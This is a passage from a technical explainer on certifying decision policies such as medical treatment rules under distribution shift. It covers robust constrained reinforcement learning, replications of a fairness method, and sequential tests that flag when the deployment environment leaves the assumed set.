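Searching over many possible shares in step 3 needs no correction for multiple tests. The worst combination of shares is unknown but fixed, and the bound at that combination fails with probability at most 5%. The highest bound found is at least as high, so it also fails with probability at most 5%.

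In the young/old hospital, the decision depends on how much shift the test allows for. If the share of old patients can rise from 20% to 80%, the true worst case is 11%, so the policy should fail. With 2,000 held-out rows, a test that ignored the shift would pass it almost every time, while a test like Shifty's would pass it for fewer than 2% of logs. If the hospital can justify assuming that the share of old patients won't exceed 40%, the bound is 8.2% and the policy passes.

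Giguere's team tested Shifty on US census records and on data from a Brazilian university that link entrance exams to later grades. Unlike models from existing methods, Shifty's models stayed within their fairness limits after the shift. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023) note in their replication, *[RE] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, that the original paper gives these results only as graphs. They reran the code on both data sets, and their results supported the fairness guarantee. They could not confirm a second claim, that Shifty loses no accuracy with enough data, partly because Shifty and the existing methods used different classifiers and optimisers.

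The same journal published a second replication, by Agafonov, Matthijsse and colleagues (2023), with the label "[¬Re]", which it uses for replications that did not succeed. Both a proof and experiments support the guarantee, but the measured failure rates deserve some caution.

### Several limits at once

A policy can usually cause more than one kind of harm. Suppose a policy for dosing a blood thinner serves two kinds of patient in equal numbers. Bleeding affects 8% of the first kind and 2% of the second, while clots affect 2% of the first and 8% of the second, so each rate is 5% overall. If the first kind can make up anywhere from 20% to 80% of patients, the worst-case rate is 6.8% for both harms, but bleeding reaches it when that share is 80% and clotting when it is 20%.

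No hospital could have both rates at 6.8%. This doesn't matter when each rate has its own limit of 7%, because meeting each limit in every environment is the same as keeping each worst case under its limit. But adding the two worst cases gives a loose bound on the total. With a limit of 12% on bleeding and clots together, the policy would fail because the bounds sum to 13.6%, although the true total is 10% whatever the mix of patients. It is better to define the combined cost first and compute a single worst case for it.

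If the policy must pass every test, each test can keep its 5% error probability. A policy that breaks a limit can pass only if the test for that limit is wrong, and the chance of that is at most 5%, however many limits there are. A correction is needed only to claim that all the reported bounds hold together. With two limits, one would compute each bound at 97.5% confidence, which raises the bound in the running example from 5.8% to 6.0%.

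### Searching for a policy that meets every limit

Finding a policy that satisfies several limits is much harder than checking one. A *robust constrained Markov decision process* states the search problem for sequences of decisions:

$$\min_\pi\; V^{0}_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad V^{i}_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi) \le \tau_i \;\text{ for every limit } i,$$

where $V^0_{\mathcal U}$ is the worst case of the cost to be minimised and $V^i_{\mathcal U}$ is the worst case of the $i$-th limited cost. *Robust Constrained-MDPs* (2020) proposed this combination, along with a method that adds the limited costs to the main one as weighted penalties. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020) took a similar approach to control problems such as robotics.

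Wang, Miao and Zou (2022), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object that both methods evaluate a policy in its worst environment but then improve it as if that environment were fixed. A new policy can have a different worst environment, so the step may not be an improvement. Their own method follows the true gradient of

$$V^{0}_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi) + \sum_i \lambda_i\big(V^{i}_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi) - \tau_i\big),$$

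and raises the weight $\lambda_i$ for as long as the policy breaks limit $i$.

With only one possible environment, this weighted sum is the policy's cost under a single combined cost function, and standard methods can minimise it. With an uncertainty set, each term may come from a different environment, as with the 13.6% above. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, show that the search can then get stuck at a bad policy, where any small change that lowers the main cost in its worst environment raises the limited cost in another by at least as much. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, prove that the optimal value of the weighted problem can differ from that of the original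 problem. Their algorithm doesn't use weights, and instead reduces a limited cost while the policy breaks that limit and otherwise lowers the main cost.

Kitamura's 2024 paper proposed following one gradient at a time and claimed the first guarantee of finding a nearly optimal policy. That result is wrong, according to a later erratum. In *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) give a counterexample to the underlying theory. It has three states, two actions and two possible environments. One policy has a worst-case cost of 0.505, and every small change to it raises that cost, so a gradient method that starts there stays there, even though another policy has a worst-case cost of 0.1. They also prove that deciding whether any policy meets several robust limits is NP-hard, even for rectangular sets.

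This hardness affects only the search for a policy. To certify a fixed policy, each worst case can still be computed with a separate robust Bellman calculation, which Grand-Clément explains works for any s-rectangular set. A hospital can therefore use any heuristic to propose a policy, then certify that policy on data the heuristic never used.

The experiments suggest that allowing for shift during training makes a pass more likely. Wang, Miao and Zou trained policies on random decision problems, a frozen lake with holes and a taxi simulator. In their uncertainty set, each step could lead to any state with probability 0.2 or 0.3. Policies trained without robustness earned more reward but broke the constraint in the worst case. The new method and the older heuristic both met it, and the new method earned more reward. But most of the quantities in the constraints were random numbers. The researchers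 also estimated the worst case with the same algorithm they used in training, instead of measuring violations in separately perturbed environments. Ma and colleagues report a similar pattern in a grid world, where a non-robust method could break the limits in the worst case and theirs did not.

### What a pass leaves open

The certificate at $\Lambda = 1.5$ does not cover situations absent from the logs, because a density-ratio set excludes them. The margin below the 10% limit can still absorb a few such cases. If a share $u$ of new patients are of kinds absent from the logs, all of them come to harm, and the rest stay within the set, the harm rate is at most $(1-u) \times 8.7\% + u$. This stays under 10% as long as $u$ is at most 1.4%. The hospital can count these patients as they arrive, before it knows any outcomes.

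The policy may also change its environment. Loan applicants adjust what they report once they learn what the lender rewards. A policy that sends more patients to intensive care may fill the beds, so that a patient's outcome depends on how the policy treated other patients. The certificate still holds if the resulting shift lies inside the set, but differences between hospitals under their old policies are poor evidence of how large that shift will be. Applying the policy to a tenth of patients first would reveal some of these effects, though a bed shortage might appear only at full scale.

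Finally, the radius may be wrong. If the real shift corresponds to $\Lambda = 2$, the same data are consistent with a harm rate of up to 11.6%.

### Checking whether the environment has left the set

Data from deployment can test the choice of radius, and the simplest checks need no outcomes. With $\Lambda = 1.5$, every kind of patient must be between 2/3 and 1.5 times as common in deployment as in the logs. If 20% of logged patients are old, the set allows shares from 13.3% to 30%. If 175 of the first 500 patients in deployment are old, the share is 35%, with a lower 95% bound of 31.5%. That bound is above 30%, so the environment is probably outside the set.

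An alarm like this means the certificate no longer applies, but the policy may still be within its limit. In the young/old example, a 35% share of old patients gives a harm rate of only 6.5%. The check can also miss a dangerous change, because outcomes can get worse while the mix of patients stays the same.

The other check is on the harm rate itself, which should not exceed 8.7% inside the set. A hospital that runs an ordinary significance test every week will eventually get a false alarm, so it needs a test that allows continuous checking. One option is a version of the sequential test that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The hospital starts with a score of 1. It multiplies the score by 12/8.7 (about 1.38) after each harmed patient and by 88/91.3 (about 0.964) after each unharmed patient, and raises the alarm if the score reaches 20. If the risk of harm never exceeds 8.7%, the chance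 of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20, however often the hospital checks.

The 12% in these factors is the harm rate that the test detects best. If the true rate is 12%, the test raises the alarm after roughly 500 patients, about 60 of whom will have been harmed. Testing against the 10% limit instead of the certified bound of 8.7% would delay the alarm until about 1,400 patients.

After a long good period, this test is slow to detect a rise in harm. After 1,000 patients with a harm rate of 5%, the test statistic is so small that a later rise to 12% would take about 3,500 patients to detect. Restarting the test every month solves this, but each restart carries up to a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the harm takes years to appear, as with deaths within ten years of surgery, no test of outcomes can detect it in time, and the hospital has to rely on the mix of patients and on early signs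 such as complications.

An alarm about harm may be false, caused by a run of bad luck. If it isn't, either the environment has moved outside the set or the original 5.8% was one of the 5% of bounds that are too low. The hospital can't tell from the alarm alone which of these happened, so it should withdraw the certificate. It can compute a new one from the patients treated since deployment. The target policy chose their treatments, so their rows need no weights for a change of policy.
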